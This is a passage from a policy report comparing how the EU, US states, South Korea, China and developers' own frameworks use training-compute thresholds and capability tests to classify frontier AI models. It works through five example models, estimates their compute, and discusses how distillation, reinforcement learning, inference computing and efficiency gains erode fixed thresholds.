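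A developer's ratings also depend on who inside the company does the assessing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that in July, a few weeks before the Astra decision, OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Outsiders have little way of judging whether such a change would weaken the ratings.

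### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI has to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards, so the main limit is OpenAI's judgement about the overall risk.

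Anthropic promises to delay a model that has crossed the automated research threshold if Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic and two rivals have equally capable models and one rival lacks strong safety measures. This may well be the most likely situation if dangerous capabilities arrive while several companies are at the frontier.

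Google DeepMind has also written that the value of its precautions depends on whether others adopt similar ones. This argument is reasonable for a pause, because a rival can use the time to catch up, but weaker for safeguards against misuse. If a careless company's model helps 100 people plan attacks, a careful company that blocks another 100 has still prevented harm, unless everyone it blocked switches to the careless company's model.

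### How ratings become legal duties

SB 53 deals with part of this problem by requiring large frontier developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they apply, and then to follow what they have written. They must also publish and justify significant changes within 30 days. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. So a company that knowingly rated a dangerous model as safe could face a penalty, but one that made an honest mistake probably wouldn't.

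Under California's SB 53, a compute threshold determines whether a model is covered, but much of what the law then requires depends on levels the developer sets itself. CSIS notes that legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. Developers therefore only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

Developers' public policies may not be the legally binding ones. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the document covered legal requirements in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its wider approach. The new document's cyber tiers are worded almost the same as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical tiers, but it doesn't repeat the explicit instruction to halt development at the top tier, so California could find that promise difficult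 to enforce. Anthropic also uses separate documents for compliance with SB 53, the California law.

The two OpenAI documents also define harm differently. OpenAI's legal framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm requires thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help someone kill 200 people might not meet that definition, but OpenAI would still have to deal with the risk under its legal framework.

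In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice must define measurable risk tiers, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model. They also commit not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The AI Office can question the reasoning behind a company's rating and demand more evidence.

The code also requires each company to have at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. In OpenAI's May 2026 framework, the highest cyber tier is Tier 3, which has the same definition as Critical. Astra has already reached Tier 3, so to keep following the code, OpenAI would have to define a more dangerous level than the one at which it once planned to halt development.

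## The same models under each rule

OpenAI's Critical rating governs how OpenAI handles GPT-6 Astra, but it does not affect whether California's or South Korea's rules cover the model. Five different models help show how far the rules agree: Astra; Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected partners in April 2026; Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI; DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025; and Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California.

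### How much compute each model took

Evo 2 is the easiest to work out. Its full version has 40 billion parameters, all active, and the Arc Institute trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 22 times the 10^23 threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order. It is less than a quarter of the EU's 10^25 threshold and about 2% of the 10^26 threshold that the US states and South Korea use. The formula is only approximate for Evo 2, because Kaplan and colleagues derived it for a different type of network, but the error would have to be more than fourfold to change any of these results. Evo 2 also exceeds the EU's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models, but that indicator applies only to models that generate language, images or video.

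DeepSeek built R1 by training the base version of DeepSeek-V3 further, so R1's total includes the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train V3. Even if the extra training had doubled that, R1's total would be about 6.6 × 10^24, still under 10^25.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is much closer to a threshold. It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses about 104.2 billion of them on each token, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens or chip-hours K3 took. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, gave 15.5 trillion tokens for an earlier model. If K3 used the same number, its pre-training took:

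6 × (104.2 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 3 per cent below the EU's threshold, and training on another half a trillion tokens would cross it. The EU also counts later training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes "substantially larger post-training compute" than K3 had. K3.1 Pro is therefore probably above 10^25, but nobody outside the company can be sure.

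Moonshot's model is very unlikely to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. 华尔街见闻 infers that Moonshot has several thousand Nvidia Hopper chips. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, 5,000 chips would need nearly two years to perform 10^26 operations.

OpenAI hasn't published a figure for Astra either, but it has disclosed enough to estimate whether the model passes 10^26. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. Even at DeepSeek's speed, that many chips would reach 10^26 in 34 days. CSIS notes that the research group Epoch AI puts OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 above 10^26, so Astra's larger run should be above it too.

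There is less evidence on Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of computing that the model took around 10^27 operations to train. His estimate would have to be ten times too high for the model to fall below the American threshold. Anthropic also tested the model under the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for California's SB 53, which suggests that the company considers the model covered by that law.

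### The results

In the table, "caught" means a model meets the rule's test, and "undecidable" means there isn't enough public information to tell whether it does. The three American states share a row because they use the same definition.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Unpublished; almost certainly above 10^26 | Unpublished; one outside guess of 10^27 | Unpublished; probably 10^25 to 10^26 | Estimated: a little over 3.3 × 10^24 | Estimated: 2.2 × 10^24 |
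| Developer's revenue | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Irrelevant below 10^26 | Irrelevant below 10^26 | Irrelevant below 10^26 |
| EU, systemic risk | Caught | Undecidable: depends on whether Anthropic supplied it in the EU | Undecidable, probably caught | Not caught unless designated | Not caught, and perhaps impossible to designate |
| California, New York, Illinois | Caught, with the heavier duties | Almost certainly caught, with the heavier duties | Not caught, on the likely figures | Not caught | Not caught |
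| South Korea | Undecidable: two conditions have no number | Undecidable, for the same reason | Not caught, on the likely figures | Not caught | Not caught |
| US classified cyber test | Undecidable: secret threshold | Undecidable: secret threshold | Not caught, if the framework excludes open models | Not caught, on the same condition | Not caught, on the same condition |
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | Caught | Almost certainly caught | Not caught, on the likely figures | Not caught | Caught by the biological line |
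| China, filing | Not caught: no public service in mainland China | Not caught, for the same reason | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| China, draft export controls | Not caught: not a Chinese export | Not caught: not a Chinese export | Caught by size, but exempt once published | Not caught | Not caught |
| Developer's own policy | Caught: rated Critical for cyber | Undecidable: restricted without a cyber level | Undecidable: Moonshot made its own judgement | Not caught: DeepSeek had no published policy then | Not caught: no published levels |

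The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 would add nothing to the table, because it named two later Anthropic models.

### Why the rules disagree

The most worrying disagreement is over Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming tasks, Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7 per cent, against 58.2 for Astra. The model also seems to be good at hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but its predecessor had scored only 33. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights have been public since early November.

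US state laws seem not to cover this model because training it took too few operations, and the federal framework, if press accounts are right, leaves it out because its weights are open. China's draft export controls cover it by parameter count but exempt it because anyone can download it. China's filing rules cover it because it is a public chatbot, which has little to do with hacking. Whether the EU's rules cover it depends on training records that only Moonshot has.

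Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data also matters because the EU distinguishes between capabilities and safeguards. Removing data could help a provider's case, since a model that never learned a skill has less capability to assess, but training the model to refuse would not. The removal didn't help Moonshot much, since 81 per cent is still a high score.

The three sets of rules start to apply to Mythos Preview at different points. California's law applies from the start of training, the EU's duties apply only if the model is on the EU market, and China's filing rules apply only if it is offered as a public service. An extremely capable model can therefore fall outside the EU and Chinese rules if only its developer and a few partners use it.

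Whether DeepSeek-R1 counts as one of the most capable models under a ranking rule depends on the date. It would probably have ranked in the world's top ten in January 2025, which would have put it under China's draft export controls if they had existed then and R1 had been closed. By late 2026, newer models had pushed it far down any ranking. No compute threshold for the most capable models covered it at either date.

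Unlike the other models, Evo 2 is covered only by a rule written for its subject, the revoked order's biological threshold. No rule in force in the table has an equivalent. Whether Evo 2 should be in a strict class is a separate question. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data as a precaution, but the count of operations would be the same if it had included them and kept the total amount of data the same. The old threshold would at least have made the developer report the model to the government, which could then have asked about the data.

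### Information, timing and objections

| Rule | Who has the information | Known before training ends? | Can outsiders check? | How it changes | How a developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The provider, then the Commission | Yes for compute, no for designation | Only by estimating compute | Delegated act | Written arguments to the Commission |
| US states | The developer | Yes | Revenue more easily than compute | New legislation | In court, if the state takes action |
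| South Korea | The developer for compute, the ministry for its reading of the other conditions | Only for compute | Only by estimating compute | Amended decree | Through the courts |
| US classified test | The NSA | No | No | The NSA's director sets a new threshold | No published procedure, but a developer can decline to take part |
| China, filing | The developer and the regulator | Yes, if the developer plans a public service | Partly, from the regulator's lists of filed services | New measures or a revised standard | The measures set out no procedure |
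| China, draft export controls | The exporter for size and compute; nobody yet for rank | Yes for size and compute, no for rank | Size, if the weights are public | Revised catalogue | Exporters can consult the ministries |
| Developers' policies | The developer | No | Only from what it publishes or lets others test | The developer rewrites the policy | Internally |

Compute thresholds do well on timing but are hard to check. Willison (2025) recorded in March 2025 that Anthropic had contacted a commentator to say that its Sonnet 3.7 model was not a 10^26 FLOP model. This statement was better evidence than any outsider had, but nobody could test it.

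Outside estimates can also miss models that score poorly on benchmarks. When Epoch AI compiled its list of models above 10^25, it looked for candidates partly by benchmark score, picking out those that did at least as well as the weakest model known to have passed the line. This is a sensible way to find models whose developers disclose little, but the list could easily omit a model that used an enormous amount of computing and scored poorly. A regulator would want to know about such a model, because the threshold would cover it despite its poor performance.

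The counts are probably also incomplete at the top. Epoch AI projected from past trends that around 30 notable models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027. In May 2026 it was tracking three, according to CSIS: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The trend may have slowed, and Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. But Mythos Preview wasn't among the three, so secrecy probably explains part of the gap.

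Capability seems easier to verify than compute for an open-weight model, contrary to the usual view. Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test how well it hacks, but only Moonshot can say how many operations were used to train it. For a closed model such as Astra, outsiders need the company's help to check either.

The same projection puts more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2030. A threshold that covers a handful of developers today would then apply to many ordinary models. California, New York and Illinois would each have to pass a law to raise it, and might not do so at the same time. The NSA can change its threshold fastest, and developers might never learn of the change.

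The EU is well ahead on handling objections because it has a written procedure for them. The American states have little need for one as long as their rules depend only on the number of operations and dollar amounts. South Korea has a greater need because two of its conditions require judgement.

### Compute first, then tests

Compute is an easy criterion to apply but a crude one, so Heim and Koessler would use it as a first filter and follow it with capability tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny.

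The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in 2024, would have combined compute and benchmarks differently. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says the act would have required developers of lower-compute models to register them in advance and run benchmarks, while developers of higher-compute models would have needed a safety plan and a permit before training or deployment. Compute would still have determined who needed a permit, so a small model that did alarmingly well on the benchmarks would not automatically have needed one.

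Which of the five models get tested depends on where the filter is set. At 10^26, only Astra and Mythos Preview would be tested. A filter at 10^25 would probably add Kimi K3.1 Pro, and one at 10^24 would include all five. A hacking test with a fixed pass mark could then keep the first three in the strict class and remove R1. Evo 2 would need a test of biological capabilities instead, since its hacking score would be close to meaningless. If the tests were good, combining the filter with these tests would sort the five models better than any single rule in the table.

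A general line at 10^23 would also create a lot of work. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counted more than 200 models above 10^23 when it was written, and opposed a general line that low because smaller general-purpose models had not posed extreme risks. An evaluation unit as small as the EU's couldn't test hundreds of models thoroughly. It could ask developers to run a short standard test, and then check their results by repeating the test on a sample of models, or on any model with a surprising result. With a separate low line for biology, the general line wouldn't have to go down to 10^23.

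The law firm Cravath argues that the criteria must be clear, and that a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. This is a fair complaint about South Korea's two conditions that have no numerical thresholds. It applies less to a compute threshold followed by a published test with a pass mark, because a developer would know from the start that it had to take the test. But the developer still couldn't know whether it would pass until it had a model to test, which could matter a great deal to a start-up paying for one large training run. Requiring only a test and a report at the first stage would limit the burden on developers who are wrongly caught.

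Of the rules in force, the EU's Act and its code of practice come closest. A model enters the class based on its compute, and evaluations that the AI Office can question then guide the safeguards. But the evaluations don't exempt a model from the basic duties unless the provider's objection succeeds. California's version is weaker because developers choose their own capability thresholds and no official has to approve them.

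The UK has no statutory threshold. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models with developers' cooperation, and the government's 2023 definition of frontier AI refers to the most advanced models of the day without giving a number. The US federal government has a test, but no threshold above which developers must take it. Congress could require every developer above California's compute threshold to take the NSA's test. That would create a two-stage rule for cyber risk, but a threshold of 10^26 would still miss Kimi K3.1 Pro.

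## How well training compute predicts dangerous capability

Kimi K3.1 Pro is good at hacking, but it would probably fall below a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. One missed model isn't enough to judge compute as a proxy, because any proxy will misclassify some models. Its usefulness depends on how closely compute tracks the capabilities regulators worry about, and on whether that relationship is weakening.

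### The case for compute and the case against

Developers know their compute in advance, and it tends to rise with capability, as Heim and Koessler argued in 2024. Compute is also hard to game. A company can train its model to score low on a hacking test, but to lower the operation count it has to train less, which usually produces a worse model.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. It adds that if a rule only requires developers to register, the harm from catching too many models is mostly extra paperwork.

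The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in the same year as Heim and Koessler that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). She also argued that thresholds written into law were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Since then, researchers have measured the relationship between compute and general capability much better, and developers have found several ways to get more capability from the same amount of training.

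### How closely compute tracks general capability

The strongest current measurement comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper compares the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45 per cent among the 122 from major developers.

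Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the improvement at the frontier to training compute, but this figure depends on an uncertain estimate. It comes from comparing the scores of Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of the period, and GPT-4.5, the best at the end. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the paper uses an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 gives 6.4 × 10^25, about 60 times less. If Epoch AI's figure is right, frontier compute grew about 80-fold over the period instead of 5,000-fold, and better methods would have to explain more of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the least certain estimates and still found that compute was the main driver, so this general conclusion is probably right even if the percentage is wrong.

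By one estimate, ten times as much training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model that scores 50 per cent would score about 69 per cent. But models vary greatly in how efficiently they use compute, even when the same developer released them at around the same time. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. An efficient model trained with 10^25 operations could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10^26, which is a larger difference than the factor of ten between the EU's and California's thresholds.

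*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It found that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same amount of capability, roughly 0.4 units. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

These results all concern general capability, and compute may well predict narrower skills less reliably. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a test of difficult mathematics, compute was still the main driver at the frontier, but the gap in efficiency between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had deliberately trained for mathematics. A developer could train for hacking or virology in the same way, so compute is probably a worse guide to those abilities than to general knowledge, though the mathematics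 result is only indirect evidence.

### Better training methods

Methods that spread across the field cut the compute needed to reach a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, according to a paper by Mertens and colleagues. Developers also have their own methods. The paper estimates that Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as they did.

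These gains matter most below the frontier. In early 2023 the smallest model from a major developer to score 15 per cent on the test, after a correction for guessing, took about 10^23.1 operations to train. A later model reached the same score with only 10^21.4, a fiftieth as many. A compute threshold therefore works best when a capability first appears, because the first model to have it will probably be very large. A year or two later, other developers can build the same capability into much smaller models, which the threshold may miss.

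These numbers may overstate the benefit to small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to the move from the LSTM to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The LSTM is an older type of network, and the Transformer underlies today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. It was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, according to figures from the same paper quoted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the pattern continues, a small laboratory gains less from new methods than OpenAI does. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, one ten-millionth of the EU's threshold, so this is a very long extrapolation.

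### Distillation

Distillation can save a great deal of compute. According to Epoch AI, an early language model called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 operations, the smaller model would need 3 × 10^24, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. But DistilBERT is tiny by today's standards, and the saving for a frontier model could be much smaller.

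Distillation may also pass on some skills better than others. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far worse than the leading American models, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. This would make sense if the American models refused to write working attacks, because their answers would then contain no such attacks for K3 to learn from. In that case, distillation would be less of a problem for a rule about hacking than for one about general capability, at least while the American models' safeguards keep working.

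### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini shows how much capability reinforcement learning can add. It scored 2.16 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, slightly above the much larger GPT-4.5 at 2.09. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, which would put it below every threshold for the most capable models. GPT-5 later scored well above both with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

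The most capable AI models have improved faster since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

The EU and the American states count reinforcement learning towards a model's total training compute, but an operation used for it may add far more capability than one used for pre-training. Two models with the same total can therefore still have very different abilities, depending on how much compute their developers used for each kind of training.

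### Computing at the time of use

Training totals also leave out the computing that a reasoning model uses while it works on a problem. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters works on one security flaw for 10 million tokens. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that takes:

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 2 × 10^18 FLOP

That is only a five-millionth of the EU's threshold, but it might be what allows the model to find the flaw.

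Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that more computing at the time of use could make a model below a compute threshold as powerful as one above it. He shows results from the ARC Prize, a puzzle competition, in which this computing rose 10,000-fold without performance levelling off. But he notes that extra computing doesn't help every model indefinitely, and that a model at GPT-4's level given 100,000 times as much might waste most of it until researchers found a way to use it. So a threshold can still be useful when users can pay for more computing, but the capability of a model just below it depends partly on who is using the model and how much they can spend.

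### Specialised training data

Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training is unusually direct evidence about the role of training data. The company filtered both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Moonshot said it wanted to keep the model's general programming skills but didn't want to publish a model that would extend the limits of what anyone could do in cyberattacks.

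In Moonshot's own test, a model had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The unfiltered version had a success rate of 90.5 per cent and the filtered version 81 per cent, so the filtered version failed twice as often. Moonshot hasn't published the compute used for either version, but the amounts were presumably similar, so the two models would look nearly identical if measured by compute alone.

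On the MMLU-Pro test that Mertens and colleagues studied, a tenfold cut in training compute would lower a model's score from 90.5 to about 81 per cent. Hacking tests may respond to compute differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the choice of training data can matter as much as the tenfold difference in compute between the EU's threshold and California's.

The filtering left most of the ability intact, since the previous version had scored only 33 per cent. Most of the improvement must have come from the further training that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro, even without the cybersecurity material, so general programming skill evidently carries over to hacking.

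Other people can also put the missing material back, because the weights are public. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model of Kimi K3's estimated size, that would be under 10^23 operations, far below the threshold in the EU's one-third rule for modified models.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

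Suppose the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of k each year. After t years, any model that would originally have needed fewer than T × k^t operations can be trained while staying below a fixed threshold of T. If T is 10^26 operations and k is 10, then after one year a developer can stay just below the threshold with a model that would originally have needed almost 10^27.

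Researchers disagree widely about k. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate of about 1.6, but it holds the data and model size fixed. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives a high estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That estimate follows the smallest model to reach each level of capability, so it measures how fast other developers can catch up.

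| Source | k | Range or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | Data and model size held fixed |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5, if their 7.5-fold gain took 1.6 years | Methods shared across the field |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50; distilled models left out |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 60 | The author's own best guess is 20, within a range of 2 to 200 |

Epoch AI's estimate, from February 2026, suits the legal thresholds best because it tries to account for all training compute, including post-training. The newsletter's author is far from sure of the estimate. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He finds it hard to believe that better algorithms alone could explain that gain, and thinks better data explains much of it. The cause makes little difference for a compute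 threshold, because either way the same capability needs fewer operations.

The following table applies Epoch AI's central estimate and the two ends of its range to a threshold of 10^26. Each figure is the compute that a model just over the threshold would have needed in the year the threshold was set.

| Years since the threshold was set | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 |
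| 2 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^29 |
| 3 | 8 × 10^26 | 10^29 | 1.25 × 10^31 |

President Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and California adopted the same figure nearly two years later. To catch the same capabilities as the original order, California would have needed a threshold of about 10^24 if the compute required for a given capability fell tenfold each year, or 2.5 × 10^25 if it only halved. The calculation assumes that this rate is the same for every developer and at every scale, which is almost certainly wrong, but if the compute required falls at all, a fixed threshold will miss some models with capabilities it originally caught.

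The falling price of running a model is a separate quantity. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but attributes only about a factor of 3 to better algorithms. The rest comes from cheaper chips and competition between companies, which lower prices without changing the number of operations needed to train a model. Epoch AI has found prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance, and putting 900 into the formula above would give an absurd result.

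Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, three years after a threshold is set, the largest model uses 125 times as much compute as the largest one did at the start. A fixed threshold then covers many models that are well behind the frontier, while the models just below it become more capable every year. Legislators would need to raise the threshold to leave out ordinary models, but lower it to cover small models that are dangerous.

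### How many models are above the thresholds

The clearest count comes from Epoch AI, though it is out of date. As of June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. The first was GPT-4, in March 2023. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

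Only two of the 33 had numerical estimates above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI labelled speculative. Eight others had no numerical estimate, so some of them might also have been above 10^26. In May 2026, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26, which included GPT-4.5 but no longer included Claude Opus 4. Counts in secondary sources conflict partly because the estimates keep changing.

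The estimates are uncertain because developers publish so little. Epoch AI labeled only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision". For several of the others, it worked backwards from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 10^24. Estimates made this way also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores, because the method relies on that relationship.

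Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 165 models (range 103 to 306) will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP.

| Threshold | Epoch AI's count, June 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | New models a month needed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 33 | 165 | About 3 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | About 2 |

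At the 2024 rate of two a month, there would be about 117 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. That is within the forecast range but well below the median, which would require a pace about 50% faster. Kumar and Manning expect the pace to increase.

The forecast for 10^26 looks less accurate. Going from three models in May 2026 to 81 at the end of 2028 would take about two and a half new ones every month. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecast a median of ten models above 10^26 by 2026, but Epoch AI could identify far fewer. Either compute has grown more slowly than the forecasters expected, or secrecy keeps some models out of the count, as it probably does with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview. A regulator's workload would be very different in each case, and only the developers have the figures to show which explanation is right.

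### Raising the threshold

Raising a compute threshold is the simplest way to deal with the growing number of models that exceed it. If the EU had raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, the number of models above it on Epoch AI's list could have fallen from 33 to as few as two. That would have spared many developers from rules meant for frontier models.

Raising a compute threshold makes it easier for dangerous models to fall below it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators have to lower the threshold if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute. But the paper adds that if somebody could eventually train such a model on a single consumer graphics chip, regulators would have no practical way to find the training run, whatever the threshold was.

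### Tying the threshold to the largest model

A threshold could instead be a fixed fraction of the compute used for the largest model to date. Kumar and Manning find that such a rule would cover a steady number of models each year, from about 7 to 22 depending on the fraction. This makes the regulator's workload predictable and prevents the rule from covering more and more ordinary models.

A threshold that rises with frontier compute also erodes faster. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year and k = 10, the capability needed to reach the threshold, measured in the compute it would originally have taken, grows by 5 × 10 = 50 times a year, compared with 10 times under a fixed threshold. After two years, it has grown 2,500 times, compared with 100 times under a fixed threshold. China's top-ten condition has the same weakness, except that it ranks models by performance instead of size.

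If the threshold is a fraction of the largest training run, one company's inefficient run could also exempt its competitors from the rules. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A threshold at a third of that would be about 1.7 × 10^26, just above Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than Opus 4 or GPT-5. And unless every developer reports its training compute, the regulator doesn't know which run is the largest, so it can't calculate the threshold.

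### Counting all computing

A wider count would include the compute used to train teacher models. The distilled model in the earlier example, whose teacher took 10^26 operations, would then go from 6 × 10^24 to 1.06 × 10^26, above both the EU's and California's thresholds. This would solve much of the distillation problem. But a tiny spam filter trained with the same teacher would also total more than 10^26. The wider count would therefore miss fewer capable models but would also cover obviously weak ones unless the rule exempted them, and someone would have to test models to decide which to exempt.

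Counting the computing used after release is harder still. If a million people each use 10^19 operations, the total is 10^25, but the model is no more dangerous than when one person used it, so the total would measure popularity. Counting only the largest amount used by any one person would track the risk more closely, but the same model could then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord describes this as a different and more challenging kind of threshold because it would depend on how people use the model. He suggests that a second, lower training threshold alongside the one at 10^26 might help. It would cover more of the models that people could strengthen with extra computing, but also many that nobody would ever strengthen this way.

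### Adjusting for efficiency

Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which is a model's training compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer used it. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, using methods ten times as efficient as those of a reference year, would count as 3 × 10^25. This would account for better algorithms and data without subjecting every inefficiently trained model to the rules.

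| Remedy | Reduces | Increases |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Over-inclusion of ordinary models | Under-inclusion of small, dangerous ones |
| Lower the threshold | Under-inclusion | Over-inclusion |
| Tie it to the largest model | Over-inclusion as the frontier grows | Under-inclusion, faster than with a fixed threshold |
| Count teacher models | Under-inclusion of distilled models | Over-inclusion of weak models with strong teachers |
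| Count computing at the time of use | Under-inclusion of reasoning models | Over-inclusion of popular but harmless models |
| Adjust for efficiency | Under-inclusion of efficient models | Either error, if the adjustment is wrong |

The adjustment would have to be different for each model, given the 41-fold gap between models from the same developer. A regulator could use an industry-wide average, but that would be much too low for the most efficient models, which a plain count of operations is most likely to miss. To find the right adjustment for a particular model, the regulator would have to measure what the model can do. It could then sort models by those results, with no need to convert them into compute.

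## How well benchmarks and capability tests identify dangerous models

A regulator who wants to sort models by capability has to choose a test, and some tests resemble real harmful use much more closely than others. General leaderboards rank models by broad abilities, such as knowledge, reasoning or programming. Domain benchmarks cover one dangerous subject, such as virology or exploiting software flaws. In a realistic exercise, a model or a person using one attempts a whole task, such as breaking into a simulated company network.

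| Kind of test | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
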